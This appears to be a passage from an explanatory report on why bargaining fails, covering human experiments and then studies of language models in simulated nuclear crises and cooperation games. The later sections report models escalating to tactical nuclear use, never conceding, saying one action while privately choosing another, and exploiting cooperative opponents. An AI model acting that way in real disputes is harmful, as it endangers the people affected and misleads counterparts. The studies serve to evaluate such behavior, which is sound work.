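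Participants imitated the obstinate types that the researchers introduced, and some made opening demands that accommodated them. But *Bargaining and Reputation* reports that people made aggressive demands too often and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts. The imitation supports the idea that people use stubbornness strategically, but the extra aggression and delay are harder to interpret. Some participants may have mistakenly expected others to give in sooner than they did. Others may have disliked conceding to someone they considered greedy, in which case holding out could have been worthwhile to them.

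### A clearer test of error

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by designing a game in which one choice is best whatever the other side does. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, did this with a sealed-offer game, similar to the double auction, that pays a bonus for reaching agreement. In an ordinary double auction, a buyer has good reason to offer less than the object is worth to it, even though some beneficial sales then fail. A large enough bonus removes this reason.

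One bonus that removes the incentive to misstate values pays each trader half the gap between the buyer's offer and the seller's. Suppose the object is worth $70 to the buyer and the seller asks for $58. An honest offer of $70 gives a price of $64, halfway between the two offers, and a bonus of $6, so the buyer gains $12. If the buyer offers $60 instead, the price falls to $59 but the bonus falls to $1, so the buyer still gains $12. An offer of $55 is below the seller's and loses the sale. The buyer therefore never gains by understating the object's value and may miss a profitable deal.

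People still misstated their values when the bonus made honesty the most profitable choice, whatever they believed about the other trader. For people who cared only about money, the failed deals therefore suggest error rather than a calculated risk. They may have carried over a habit from ordinary haggling, where exaggeration is often profitable.

Spite remains a possible explanation. With the bonus just described, a buyer who offers $60 instead of $70 costs the seller $10 and loses nothing, provided the sale still goes through. Researchers could separate spite from error by replacing the other trader with a computer whose earnings go to nobody. A person who was only trying to hurt the other trader should then become honest.

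These experiments suggest that rational risk-taking and error both contribute to bargaining failure. As the theories predict, people fight more when promises aren't binding, and they imitate stubborn bargainers when doing so may benefit them. They also miss deals for reasons that strategic reasoning doesn't explain. An AI agent that made fewer errors might avoid those losses, but it would still have the same incentives to fight when promises aren't binding.

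### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some researchers have begun to put AI models into simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On each turn, each model first assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. As in the 80/20 game, neither model could see the other's current choice. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

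Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to the starting position, which the models did 6.9% of the time. The table shows the share of games in which each model crossed each of three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
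|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The outcomes in the last column don't reliably show what the models chose. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through the simulation's random accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its one case.

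Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If the second explanation is right, refusing to concede could be a reasonable policy given what a model believes, even when it ends badly.

The games don't show how often the models missed a deal that both would have preferred. Every game had a winner, decided by the final balance between the two sides if neither achieved a knockout. No settlement could benefit both models if their only goal was to win, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other, but many could if they also aimed to protect the lives of their imaginary citizens. The rules don't determine which goal a model has, so the games can't show whether its refusal to concede was ex ante optimal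 or a mistake.

Role-play makes the models' goals even harder to identify. The leader of one of the two states was described as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that backing down could cause allies to defect. A model that escalates under these instructions may be portraying its character accurately, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would do with real resources at stake, or of whether it has stable preferences about such conflicts.

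### What the models expected of each other

Because the study recorded forecasts as well as actions, it provides some evidence of what the models believed before they chose. Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on the scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be.

The largest failures came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. It won six of eight games with a deadline, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats might conceal a coming strike, but still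 forecast a milder action.

This resembles Alice's problem in predicting Bob from his record in small disputes. GPT-5.2's opponents relied on its behavior in turns when it could safely wait to predict what it would do when waiting was no longer safe. GPT-5.2's late escalation could also be rational for a player that valued only victory. If holding back means certain defeat, such a player is better off taking a gamble with even a small chance of winning.

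It is less clear that its opponents reasoned badly. A model that saw a 30% chance of a nuclear strike and a 70% chance of restraint would be right to forecast restraint, but whether it should escalate would also depend on how much it had to lose. Assessing that choice requires the model's probability for each possible response to each of its own actions. The models stated their confidence in a single forecast, which is only part of this information. Their written reasoning may provide some of the rest, if it reflects what actually produced the choice.

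The study provides limited support for the concern that credibility can make conflict worse. Payne found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and that conflict accelerated when both sides had high credibility, meaning a record of doing what they had announced. No model could bind itself or inspect the other's strategy, so the games do not test the conditional commitments that more advanced agents might use.

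Payne's results also don't show whether greater capability makes conflict more or less likely, because the three models came from different companies and differed in many ways besides capability. The effect of deadlines is uncertain too. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

### The effects of framing and prompting

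Other work suggests that these results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers describe the situation. Payne reports that Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. In a 2025 study of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did very badly in hostile groups.

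*The Multi-Agent Minefield* examines framing more directly by turning scenarios from a database of AI risks into games and asking models for advice. Presenting a scenario in game-theoretic terms made the models more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium and less likely to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. Adding a suitable prompt before the scenario made the best outcomes more likely.

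A shift towards equilibrium play makes everyone worse off in a Prisoner's Dilemma but can prevent a clash in the 80/20 game. A model could therefore become worse at solving collective action problems and better at avoiding incompatible demands. Averaging results across many kinds of game could hide these opposite effects.

The influence of prompts is encouraging for developers who want models to cooperate, but it limits what we can conclude from any single test. If one sentence of instructions can change how a model bargains, an AI agent in a real dispute may behave quite differently depending on who wrote its instructions, and that person may want it to win.

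### Testing models on safe Pareto improvements

Models may also differ in whether they would use the devices that make conflict less harmful. Surrogate goals, one such device, are relatively easy to test. An agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent the burning of money should react to a threat to burn money exactly as it reacts to an ordinary threat. Experiments with language-model agents compared four ways of producing this reaction. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, and scaffolding, which surrounds it with additional software, produced it more precisely than simple prompting. Scaffolding performed best after accounting for side effects on the model's other behavior. Developers can therefore install the intended response to some extent, but the experiments don't show that a model would choose to adopt it.

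Understanding safe Pareto improvements well enough to choose them seems to be harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's anecdotal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them, even with substantial background material, though the models help with some conceptual tasks. The planned evaluations would separately test, among other things, whether a model can recognize a safe Pareto improvement from a definition, suggests one where it would clearly help, and looks into such options before making an irreversible commitment.

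*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses what should count as an unambiguous failure. The evaluations have to distinguish a model that refuses for a sound reason, such as evidence that its opponent would demand more, from one that refuses because it misunderstands its opponent's incentives.

The center expects clear failures to appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. It plans to start with conversations, then study negotiations between AI agents, possibly including Payne's nuclear crisis simulation. In that simulation, each side chooses only its own actions, so researchers would need to add a way for both to accept a less destructive substitute for war. They could then record what each model expected the other to demand with and without the substitute, and check whether refusing the substitute made sense given those expectations.
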